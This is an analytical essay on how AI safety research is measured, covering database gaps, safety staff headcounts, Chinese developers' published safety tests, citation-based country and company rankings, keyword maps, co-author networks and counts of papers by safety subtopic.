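Some secret military research probably counts as safety research under a broad definition, since military laboratories have good reason to test whether their systems work reliably. Without knowing how much other AI research these laboratories do, no one can tell whether leaving out their work raises or lowers safety research's share of all AI research.

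Civilian agencies often publish their work as reports on their own websites. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, issued a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison. GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) than other Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The assessment is safety research by either definition, but a database built from journals, conferences and preprint servers would normally not contain it.

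China has a similar programme. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes tests by a government-affiliated research institute. The institute launched its safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part. In November 2025 it published a research report on AI safety, which an English-language database of papers would miss because of both its format and its language.

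Chinese journals are a larger gap. Earlier versions of ETO's corpus covered them better, but ETO and many other organisations outside China have since lost access. ETO therefore limits its Almanac to English-language articles. OpenAlex, which Stanford HAI uses, also has breaks in its coverage of Chinese publications, so a sudden change in its Chinese totals may be due to a change in coverage.

These gaps make both China's output and the world's look too small, which matters most when analysts rank countries. The effect on safety's share of research is unknown, because nobody has applied ETO's definition to the missing journals. Translating a list of keywords wouldn't be enough, because the usual Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and a simple search would return many ordinary cybersecurity papers.

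### Recent papers

Databases index new papers with a delay, which can hide most of a field's growth. If the number of safety papers rises by 33% in a year, but the database has indexed all of the previous year's papers and only 80% of the new year's, measured growth is about 6%.

The delay affects safety's share of AI papers less than it affects the count of safety papers, because other AI papers are delayed too. If databases pick up both groups at the same speed, the share does not change. The speeds may differ, since preprints can appear in a database within days while some journals take much longer. An analyst can reduce the problem by comparing yearly totals recorded the same number of months after each year ended. Conference counts mostly avoid the problem because organisers publish complete lists of accepted papers.

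### Counting people

A staff count can include people who never publish. In March 2026, a Bloomberg columnist asked the leading AI companies how many people they had working on safety. They declined to say, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. According to the column, which Mint also carried, Glass.ai identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

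OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates of their safety staff were too low, but none gave its own figure. xAI did not reply. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" its safety staff. The dispute is partly about definitions, as it is with papers. An engineer who makes a model more reliable while improving it for customers might count as safety staff under a broad definition but not a narrow one.

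Glass.ai's method could also have made the number too high. It counted fellows on temporary contracts and people in bug bounty schemes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and some of them may not be among the 11,000 employees. But those employees include people in sales, law and administration, so safety's share of research staff alone would be higher.

Even a large error would leave safety staff in a minority. If Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, their true share would be under 7%, and it would reach a third only if Glass.ai missed about nine in ten. The estimate is good enough to show that few employees work mainly on safety, but too rough to rank the companies or track changes from year to year.

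Headcounts also leave out computing power, which many experiments need. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research under a new team, then dissolved the team within a year. A staff count would show the researchers' departures but not their loss of computing power. Headcounts will become even less informative as AI systems do more of the research.

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese looked beyond the big companies and estimated the full-time equivalent staff of 119 organisations. The total rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. McAleese's technical category includes work on alignment, security, interpretability (finding out how models work internally) and evaluation.

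Over the same three years, the number of staff nearly tripled, while the tracker's count of safety papers rose more than 15-fold. Much of the difference probably comes from researchers who do not work for a safety organisation. In 2019, five of the tracker's nine safety papers had links to the dedicated safety organisations and funders it follows, but by 2026 the share had fallen to about 16%. A professor who writes one safety paper a year and otherwise works on other subjects adds to the paper count but may never appear in a staff count. Staff figures are therefore a better measure of how many people have made safety their job, though the papers are better evidence of how far interest has spread.

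### Counting published safety tests

Companies often report tests of their models in the documents that accompany a release, which a count of papers may miss. SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, searched for safety test results for 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. According to Reuters' account in The Indian Express, *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, SemiAnalysis found published results for 31 of the releases, only nine of which had them by launch day. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases.

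A result counted only if it concerned a named model and a specific issue, such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A company's general statement that it had tested a model for safety did not count. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) adds that the researchers examined model cards (documents that describe a model and its limits), release notes and technical reports. They did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions.

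That last rule strongly affects the percentage. A company that releases one model in ten sizes and publishes safety tests only for the largest is counted as publishing tests for one release in ten. The 3.6% therefore probably understates how often a family of models has at least one published test. Companies also name and divide their releases differently, so SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank them on safety. The total also combines 741 models intended for products with 116 research models, although an untested model in wide use matters much more than an untested experiment.

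SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model (one of the most advanced) with published tests of dangerous capabilities across cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding avoids most of the problems above because it concerns the models that matter most for catastrophic risk and does not depend on how many smaller versions a company releases.

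Neither finding shows that the companies failed to test their models, because they may have tested them privately. A search of company documents could also miss outside tests, such as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis did not give comparable figures for American developers. Leading American companies have published safety documents for some major releases, but without a count by the same rules, the 3.6% is not evidence that Chinese companies disclose less.

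### Evidence that companies cannot or will not publish

Some of the most important evidence about AI research exists only inside companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined some of this evidence at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research. Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff.

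Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times and estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. A document Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR said its figure was higher because it included data from models Anthropic had not yet released. Someone relying on published information would therefore have underestimated the pace.

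The public still cannot see most of the evidence METR found most useful, because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information from the report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could have given other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

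This reason for withholding research applies to capabilities much more often than to safety. It supports the view that safety makes up a larger share of a company's publications than of its work, though one case isn't enough to estimate how much larger.

Safety claims can depend on private evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on such evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used its models. A database could list the risk report without containing any of the data behind it.

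Inside access has its own weaknesses. METR studied one company, at that company's invitation, and acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret some of the data, so even full access would not have settled the matter. METR was also measuring how fast capabilities improve, not how much of Anthropic's research concerns safety. An assessor with similar access to staffing and computing records could estimate that share directly, and a company could publish the percentage without revealing its methods.

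## Citation counts and rankings of countries and companies

A citation shows that later researchers thought a paper worth mentioning. They may have built on its method, used its software, disputed its findings or listed it as background, and a citation count adds all of these together. A high count is good evidence that other researchers noticed a paper and much weaker evidence that they found it correct. The count also leaves out uncited uses, such as a company adopting a published safety test for its own models, and includes citations that researchers trade or add just to raise their scores.

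### Comparing papers of the same field and age

Citation rates vary widely between fields. ETO found that the average AI safety paper from 2018 through 2023 had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI paper. A safety paper with 20 citations is therefore above average for AI research as a whole but below average for safety research.

A paper's age also affects its citation count, because citations take time to accumulate. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that AI papers cite work from two years earlier more than work of any other age. A paper from last year has yet to reach its peak citation rate, and a raw count ranks it below older papers that may be no better.

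The usual way to correct for field and age is to list the most-cited 10% of papers from each year. The totals in ETO's latest tables imply about 5,600 such papers out of about 56,000 on AI safety, so ETO evidently ranks safety papers against one another rather than against all of science. This removes most, but not all, of the advantage papers get from their field and age. A paper from January is still compared with one from December, and in the newest year a few citations can determine which papers make the list.

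### The latest country table

The United States leads ETO's table for 2019 through 2024, with 11,829 safety papers, and China is second with 6,772. The last column below, calculated from ETO's figures, shows how many of each country's papers are among the top-cited 10%.

| Country | Safety papers | Share of all | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per paper | Top-cited papers | Share of top-cited | Own papers that are top-cited |
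|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 | 30% | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 | 916 | 16% | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 | 264 | 5% | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 | 313 | 6% | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13.0 | 100 | 2% | 4.3% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 39.8 | 209 | 4% | 14.1% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 50.9 | 230 | 4% | 19.4% |

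The United States has 30% of top-cited safety papers and China has 16%. The United States has 1.8 times as many top-cited papers mainly because it has 1.7 times as many safety papers overall. An American paper is barely more likely than a Chinese one to be highly cited, so the top-cited shares alone don't show that American safety papers are much better.

American papers, however, average 35% more citations than Chinese papers. Much of that gap is probably due to age. Chinese output more than quadrupled over the period, so a larger share of it is recent and has had little time to collect citations. A few very highly cited papers can also raise an average without much effect on the top-cited count.

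### Why the American share fell

In ETO's previous release, which covered 2018 through 2023, the United States had 30% of safety papers and 44% of the top-cited ones. In the next release, its shares were 21% and 30%. China's share of all safety papers stayed at 12%, and its share of the top-cited ones fell from 18% to 16%. Someone comparing the two releases could easily write that American safety research had collapsed.

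Thirty per cent of 45,000 papers is about 13,500, so the American count fell by roughly 1,700 between the two releases. The releases share five of their six years, and the newer one replaces 2018 with 2024. That should have raised the count, since ETO's figures show American output 66% higher in 2024 than in 2019. The drop must therefore come from changes in the data.

ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes several such changes. ETO rebuilt the way it matches authors to organisations and countries, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others, and it warned that some publication counts had fallen as a result. It also removed Web of Science, which lost it about 7% of its publications, and checked that this loss was fairly uniform across regions and fields. If it was, the removal would lower the American count but barely change the American share, so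 the new affiliation matching is the more likely cause.

Google ranked first among organisations for the number of AI safety papers in the previous release and ranks seventh in the new one. The rankings use six-year totals, so a real change in one year's research could not easily explain the drop.

Two rough estimates, both taking ETO's new total as given, show how much of the nine-point fall is due to revision. If the American count had stayed at 13,500, it would be 24% of the new total, so revision accounts for at least three points. If American output rose steadily between 2019 and 2024, the change of years should have added about 1,000 papers, raising the share to about 26%, and revision then accounts for about five points. The rest of the fall may be real, because output grew faster in every other country in the table. The exact split is unknown because ETO has not published AI safety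 counts under the old and new methods for the same papers. Trends are best measured within a single release.

### Whole and fractional counting

ETO credits each contributing country with a full paper, and this choice can decide which of two countries ranks higher. Suppose two papers each have one author in Singapore and four in Germany, and a third has authors only in Singapore. ETO's rule gives Singapore three papers and Germany two. Fractional counting, which divides each paper according to where its authors work, gives Singapore 1.4 and Germany 1.6.

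| Paper | Authors | Singapore, whole | Germany, whole | Singapore, fractional | Germany, fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in Singapore, 4 in Germany | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 in Singapore, 4 in Germany | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 in Singapore | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **3** | **2** | **1.4** | **1.6** |

Singapore leads by three papers to two under whole counting, but Germany leads by 1.6 to 1.4 under fractional counting. The ranking also depends on how fractional counting divides credit. If each joint paper were split equally between the two countries, Singapore would lead by two papers to one.

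Both methods are valid, but they measure different things. Whole counting measures how many papers a country contributed to, which suits someone looking for collaborators. Fractional counting comes closer to measuring how much of the work took place there. In ETO's table, Germany is only 117 papers ahead of the United Kingdom, so a change of method could easily reverse their order. The United States leads China by more than 5,000 papers and would probably stay ahead.

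### The AI Index's national figures

China publishes the most AI papers overall. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, China had 17.8% of AI publications in 2024, Europe 11.1%, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%. China also received 20.6% of citations, Europe 19.5% and the United States 12.6%.

Papers with no known country in the database were the largest group, at 39.3%. A year earlier, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put that group at 20.7% and China at 23.2%. China's share of papers with a known country did not fall between the two editions, although the share of all papers attributed to China fell by more than five points.

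| | Published share, 2023 | Published share, 2024 | Share of known, 2023 | Share of known, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23.2% | 17.8% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| India | 9.2% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| United States | 9.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Unknown | 20.7% | 39.3% | – | – |

This correction assumes that the missing papers come from the same mix of countries as the rest, which nobody has shown. Missing papers are still a safer explanation than a sudden decline in all three countries at once.

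The AI Index also calculates its shares differently from ETO. Stanford HAI and ETO both give each country one count per paper, but the AI Index's published shares add up to exactly 100%, so they seem to be shares of all the country counts. ETO's are shares of papers and can add up to more than 100%.

The United States still leads in the number of papers among each year's 100 most-cited AI papers, but its count fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while China's rose from 33 to 41. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024. If at least six of those had no author in mainland China, combining Hong Kong's papers with mainland China's would put China first. Because the list has only 100 papers, a few very popular ones can change the order.

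A third ranking covers research closer to safety. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) used keywords to find papers on privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety at six leading conferences. The United States led in 2024 by 788 papers to 322, but China led in 2025 by 812 to 394.

Stanford HAI calls this reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally. A change in research alone is unlikely to explain it, because the American share of these papers would have had to fall from 62% to 26% in one year, at the same conferences, while the total rose by 19%. A change in how affiliations are recorded would explain it more easily, although Stanford HAI reports no such change for these conferences. Until someone checks the affiliations, the 2025 ranking is poor evidence that China has overtaken the United States in responsible AI research.

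### Companies in the rankings

Google leads ETO's ranking of companies with 363 safety papers, followed by Microsoft with 326 and IBM with 241. Google's papers average about 200 citations, four times the American average. The German engineering company Bosch is eighth with 93 papers, which fits ETO's broad definition of safety. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, though the tenth company had only 76 papers over six years. Both publish much of their research on their own websites.

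Company rankings also depend on how the records name each company. ETO's database does not group divisions under their parent company, so papers from Google Research and Google Cloud can count as the work of two organisations. A company that publishes under one name will rank higher than an equally productive company that publishes under several.

### Company money and citations

Company-funded papers attract more citations, which matters to funders who use citations to choose grantees. Gnewuch and Ruas studied 49,811 papers published at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 through 2022 and used the acknowledgements to sort them by funder. Their title refers to Big Tech, but they counted a paper as company-funded if it was backed by any firm they could identify.

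| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

The h5-index is the largest number h for which h papers from the five years have at least h citations each. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers reached high citation rates, compared with 4% of other funded papers and 2% of unfunded ones. These percentages are each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers, so the citation threshold is 570 for company-funded papers, 893 for other funded papers and 380 for unfunded ones. A larger group also tends to have a higher threshold and a smaller percentage of papers that reach it, even if its papers are just as well cited. The medians are better evidence, and they still show that a company-funded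 paper has about twice the citations of one with other funding.

Gnewuch and Ruas also propose a Citation Preference Ratio, which compares the citations a group receives with the number it would receive if citations were spread evenly over all papers:

Citation Preference Ratio = citations to the group / (all citations × the group's share of papers)

If company-funded papers are 10 of 100 papers, they would be expected to receive 100 of 1,000 citations. If they receive 150, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no preference. In the study, the ratio for company-funded papers rose above 1 by 2021. Unfunded papers still had a higher ratio until 2022, which seems inconsistent with their low citation averages, and Gnewuch and Ruas don't reconcile the two results.

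The study's title also attributes "greater insularity" to company-funded work, meaning that such papers favour one another in their reference lists. They cited company-funded work at a rate about two percentage points above the average across the three groups, but each of the other two groups favoured its own papers even more.

This does not show that company money improves research, or even that it causes the extra citations. Companies can hire and fund people who are already well known. They can also pay for computing power and release tools that become widely cited, as Meta did with PyTorch, a machine learning library. The groups also differ in subject. Language and vision research make up 58% of the company-funded papers, and the table does not compare papers within the same field and year. Some company research may be in the unfunded group, because employees writing about their own work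 may have no funder to acknowledge.

Funding also predicts very little about how often any single paper is cited. Gnewuch and Ruas found a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations. The square of the correlation gives the share of variation that funding accounts for, which is about 1.8%, not the 13.3% they concluded.

A funder that ranked applicants by citations would tend to favour those with company backing, who may need a grant least. This is a particular problem in AI safety, where philanthropists often want to fund research on questions that companies neglect. Citations are more useful for finding candidates the funder has never heard of, but choosing among them takes someone who can read the papers. Gnewuch and Ruas themselves warn that citation figures should not justify favouring one source of funding over another.

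### From a lead in papers to a lead in AI

According to one argument, a country that leads in publications should sooner or later lead in technology. The reasoning is that a country that produces many papers must have many trained researchers, and that citations show other researchers use the results. Companies need both skilled people and useful results to build advanced systems.

Citation rankings are weak evidence of who leads in AI, because the organisations that build the most advanced systems contribute little to them. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 and universities alone produced one. Yet the number of top-100 papers from companies working alone fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024. Which country is ahead also depends on which of three reasonable indicators is used. China led in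 papers and citations in 2024, but the United States released 50 notable models in 2025 to China's 30. Stanford HAI's web page for the chapter gives 59 and 35, probably because the underlying list keeps growing. On performance, the report puts the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026.

ETO warns against judging who is ahead from its Almanac alone. It notes that a country's position also depends on how well it commercialises and deploys technology, and on whether it has organisations that can use and govern that technology.

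A lead in safety papers is even weaker evidence of a lead in safety. Published methods are available to everyone, so a Chinese company can adopt an American technique, and an American company can ignore it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports on two sets of safety tests, one by Concordia AI in China and one by FAR.AI in the United States. In both, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did best, followed by Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, with Chinese models further behind. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, most of the difference between American and Chinese models disappears. Yet neither company is in ETO's top ten, which Google leads.

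There is still a good case for using the rankings. Without them, a ministry would probably rely on the impressions of its own advisers, who know the places they studied and the people they meet at conferences. An adviser in London or Washington could easily overlook Singapore, which is not among the ten largest producers of safety papers but is seventh for top-cited ones, or Tsinghua University, which has more top-cited safety papers than any other organisation, with 145. Large differences also remain despite most of the problems above. The United States and China take the first two places in both ETO releases, among all papers and among the top-cited ones. Published research is close to what matters when deciding whom to invite to a workshop or where to look for peer reviewers. The case is much weaker for small differences in rank, changes between releases and claims about whose AI is safer.

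### China's growth in papers and its shortage of independent funding

The 365% growth in Chinese safety papers does not necessarily mean that AI safety is well funded in China. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, argued in 2026 that independent AI safety work there has almost no money. It described an underfunded PhD track and only a handful of jobs. For comparison, it estimated that Western philanthropists spend $250 million to $600 million a year on AI safety.

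ChinaTalk attributes much of this to law. China's 2016 Charity Law places charitable work under Communist Party leadership, and donors mostly give to approved causes such as health and education. Another 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and puts them under the supervision of the public security authorities. In the following years, many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% of it at home.

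Both accounts can be true, because most of the papers don't come from independent organisations. Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences are second and third in ETO's ranking of all organisations, and Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are among its top ten companies. ChinaTalk names state-backed bodies as the largest safety institutions. One of them, Shanghai AI Lab, accounts for roughly a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese research on the safety of advanced models, and it also develops its own models. ETO's count would also include a professor's papers on making image recognition more reliable, funded by a state grant rather than a charity.

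In ChinaTalk's view, independent funding gives researchers time to pursue questions that neither the government nor a leading company yet considers important. This work may produce few papers and attract few citations in its early years, so a country could climb the rankings without any of it. A foreign funder would therefore be wrong to conclude from the growth figure that Chinese researchers need no support. A funder that decided to help would still need a Chinese partner acceptable to the authorities, and ChinaTalk doubts that the authorities would allow large-scale foreign funding.

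## Topic breakdowns, keyword maps and co-author networks

Rankings show who publishes on AI safety, but funders also want to know which parts of the subject have too few researchers. Analysts try to find these gaps with keyword maps, research clusters, co-author networks and counts of papers by subtopic. Readers tend to treat crowded areas as well served and empty ones as opportunities.

### How a keyword map works

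To build a keyword map, a program splits titles and abstracts into words, identifies the nouns and adjectives, and extracts phrases such as "reward model". It merges plurals and other variants, and an analyst may also merge synonyms. The program then drops phrases that reveal little about a paper's subject. *Science mapping*, an entry in the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO), contrasts "method", which probably occurs in most scientific papers, with the rarer "cardiovascular", which narrows the topic a great deal.

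Next, the program counts the papers in which each pair of terms appears together. Raw counts favour common terms, which turn up alongside almost everything, so the program normalises them. VOSviewer, a widely used free mapping program, does this by default with a measure called association strength:

association strength = papers with both terms / (papers with term A × papers with term B)

An algorithm then groups strongly linked terms into clusters, and the program draws the map with strongly linked terms close together.

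Suppose "alignment" appears in 200 papers. The table shows its links to other terms in this invented corpus.

| Term paired with "alignment" | Papers with that term | Papers with both | Association strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reinforcement learning" | 1,000 | 40 | 0.0002 |
| "interpretability" | 100 | 10 | 0.0005 |
| "interpretability" or "explainability", merged | 400 | 16 | 0.0002 |

Four times as many papers mention alignment together with reinforcement learning as mention it together with interpretability. But alignment appears in 10% of interpretability papers and only 4% of reinforcement learning papers, so after normalising for the number of papers on each topic, its link with interpretability is two and a half times as strong. This difference disappears if the analyst treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, even though the papers are the same.

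Both choices are defensible. Roytburg and Miller list both words as safety keywords. Silva and Oduro classify interpretability research as safety if it yields general insight into how models work, but classify explanations for the people a system affects as ethics. A reader who sees only the finished map can't tell which choice the analyst made.

Drawing the map adds another distortion. A flat page can rarely show the links between hundreds of terms accurately, so two closely linked terms can end up far apart. ISKO compares them to two distant points on a sheet of paper that would touch if someone bent the sheet. The map only approximates association strength, so a wide gap between two terms is a reason to look up the actual value.

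### A keyword map of AI safety

*AI Safety for Everyone* includes a keyword map made with VOSviewer from the titles and abstracts of 383 papers. The program counted each term once per paper, kept only terms that appeared in at least 10 papers, and grouped them into four clusters. The largest contains terms about people, society, trust and accountability. The others cover safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning (training on labelled examples), and attacks on neural networks and defences against them.

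The review argues from these clusters that AI safety continues older traditions of engineering safety. That may well be true, but the choice of search terms made this result likely. The reviewers searched for words for AI combined with "safe", "robust", "align" and their variants. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, and the largest group of papers by type of risk concerned noise and outliers in data. The reviewers screened the 2,783 candidates by hand and kept the 383 that met their standard for safety research. This screening couldn't add papers that the search had missed, though the reviewers found some of those by following references from 11 influential papers.

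The map is also poorly suited to finding neglected topics. A term had to appear in at least ten of the 383 papers (2.6%) to be included, so a topic whose terms appeared in only nine would be missing. The blank areas on the map are gaps between topics that already have plenty of papers.

In 1997, the bibliometrician Loet Leydesdorff raised a more basic objection, that words change meaning across fields and over time and so can't reliably stand for scientific ideas. Jean-Pierre Courtial, who helped develop the method, replied in 1998 that a keyword map uses words only as links between texts and does not depend on what they mean. As a practical remedy, ISKO mentions mapping a short period and a field whose members use words in much the same way.

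Courtial replies by defending the map as a record of which texts share vocabulary. This defence is less help to a funder, who has to decide what the researchers in a region labelled "alignment" are doing. The practical remedy suits AI safety poorly because the vocabulary has changed quickly and the papers come from several fields.

### Research clusters and the early policy trials

Research clusters avoid some of these problems because they rely on citations. One way to form them is co-citation analysis, which links papers that later authors cite together. The method dates from 1973, and in 1977 the information scientist Henry Small used it to map research on collagen, producing one of the first modern science maps.

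Policy trials soon followed. Healey, Rothman and Hoch (1986) reported on one in *An experiment in science mapping for research planning*. In 1987 Diana Hicks published a critique of co-citation analysis as a tool for science policy. Franklin defended the method, and Hicks replied with *Limitations and more limitations of co-citation analysis/bibliometric modelling* (1988). In *A cautionary view of co-citation analysis*, Hicks (1991) proposed seven questions to ask of any co-citation map and hoped they would narrow the gap between "the true believers and the radical critics".

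Critics in that period pointed out that co-citation analysis leaves out much of the literature, because it can place a paper only if enough later papers cite it. This matters little in a search for the most active research, which attracts plenty of citations, but it is a serious fault in a search for research gaps, because papers on neglected topics are the most likely to be missing.

An expert can read only a tiny part of the literature and may favour friends or familiar ideas, while a map of science combines the choices of thousands of authors. Defenders of these maps reasonably argue that individual biases cancel out with enough papers, but biases that many authors share remain. For example, ISKO notes that papers in languages other than English tend to receive fewer citations, and adding more papers does not correct that.

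*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) is the main study of AI safety clusters. It used CSET's Map of Science to look for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be instead of receiving a fixed one. Toner and Acharya began with 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of their keywords and at least half concerned AI. They read 20 to 30 titles per cluster and cut the list to 13. They then sampled papers from each and kept the clusters where at least 40% of the sample seemed relevant, which left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers.

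Three of the eight clusters, with 6,154 papers, dealt with robustness. Two dealt with interpretability (5,004 papers) and three with reward learning (about 4,000). The largest robustness cluster, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail, such as stickers that cause it to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A count of robustness papers alone would not have shown that most of them were about this one problem.

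The method also left out some relevant work. One of the clusters that Toner and Acharya rejected covered language models. It mixed research on how these models represent language internally, which they considered relevant to interpretability, with general work on building and testing the models. A funder looking only at the final eight clusters would have missed this research. Toner and Acharya expected such omissions and called their study exploratory.

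Clusters also change when an algorithm regroups the papers. CSET updated its map in August 2021, before the study came out, and the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form. Toner and Acharya listed the closest match for each in the new map. Anyone tracking a cluster's growth over several years needs to check that it still contains mostly the same papers.

### Who writes papers together

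A co-author network links researchers who have written papers together. Roytburg and Miller built one from the 4,564 authors, out of 20,690, who had at least two papers in the study. They report that 83.1% of the collaborations in this network were within safety or within ethics.

The result depends on how they sorted the authors. For each paper, they divided the number of safety keywords by the total number of safety and ethics keywords. Authors whose papers contain only safety keywords are "pure" safety authors, those whose papers contain only ethics keywords are "pure" ethics authors, and everyone else is mixed.

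Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side or the other, which can't be right. A paper by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could contain neither ethics nor safety keywords, so the filter would have removed it. A network of pure authors would therefore have no collaborations between the two fields, and the figure would be 100%. The calculation must have included mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller most likely assigned each mixed author to the field that their keywords favoured.

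Sorting researchers into fields by their papers' keywords is reasonable, but it tends to put co-authors in the same field whatever their interests, because they share papers and therefore keywords. Suppose every researcher writes three papers, each paper is equally likely to be about safety or ethics, and researchers are assigned to the field that most of their papers are about. Two researchers with no papers in common would be in the same field 50% of the time, compared with 62.5% if they shared one paper and 75% if they shared two.

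Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among the authors. This breaks the connection between a shared paper and a shared label, so the real network naturally looks much more divided than the shuffled ones. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then sort the authors again. The 83.1% is high enough that some of the division would probably survive, but nobody has measured how much.

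The choice of keywords could bias the result in either direction. For example, the safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which might easily appear in a fairness paper's description of an experiment. That paper would count as mixed, and its authors would look closer to safety than they are. An easy check would be to repeat the analysis using Gemini's classification of each paper instead of the keywords.

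Other parts of the study provide weaker evidence of a divide. Roytburg and Miller measured the share of author pairs connected by a chain of five or fewer collaborations. It was 16.9% for pairs with one author in each field, 23.6% for two safety authors and 15.0% for two ethics authors. A safety author and an ethics author were slightly more likely to be connected than two ethics authors. The safety–ethics share was below the 21.5% expected with shuffled labels, but much of the difference comes from how well connected safety authors are to one another.

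Roytburg and Miller also warn that links between safety and ethics depend on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two fields, but shuffling the safety and ethics labels only lowered this to 86.4%. The network would therefore depend on these authors almost as much even if the two fields mixed freely.

Large teams strongly influence any such network, because a paper with ten authors creates 45 links and a paper with three creates three. Co-authorship also misses people who read and use one another's work without writing together, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. A funder considering a joint programme for safety and ethics researchers can reasonably conclude from the study that most of them write with people in their own field. The precise size of the divide is much less certain, particularly because Silva and Oduro would class most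 of the study's safety papers as something else.

### Two counts of the same subtopics

Counts by subtopic seem simpler than maps. Both the conference tracker in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* and Silva and Oduro's study assign each safety paper to one main subtopic, and they share most of their category names.

| Subtopic | Tracker: papers | Tracker: share | Silva and Oduro: papers | Silva and Oduro: share |
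|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% | 761 | 34.9% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% | 127 | 5.8% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) | 286 | 12.3% | 422 | 19.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% | 124 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% | 11 | 0.5% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% | 19 | 0.9% |
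| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% | 14 | 0.6% |
| Control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do) | 9 | 0.4% | 2 | 0.1% |
| Model organisms (models built to show a fault such as deception) | 5 | 0.2% | 3 | 0.1% |

The two studies found similar numbers of safety papers overall, but the tracker has more than twice as many on scheming and deception and five times as many on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

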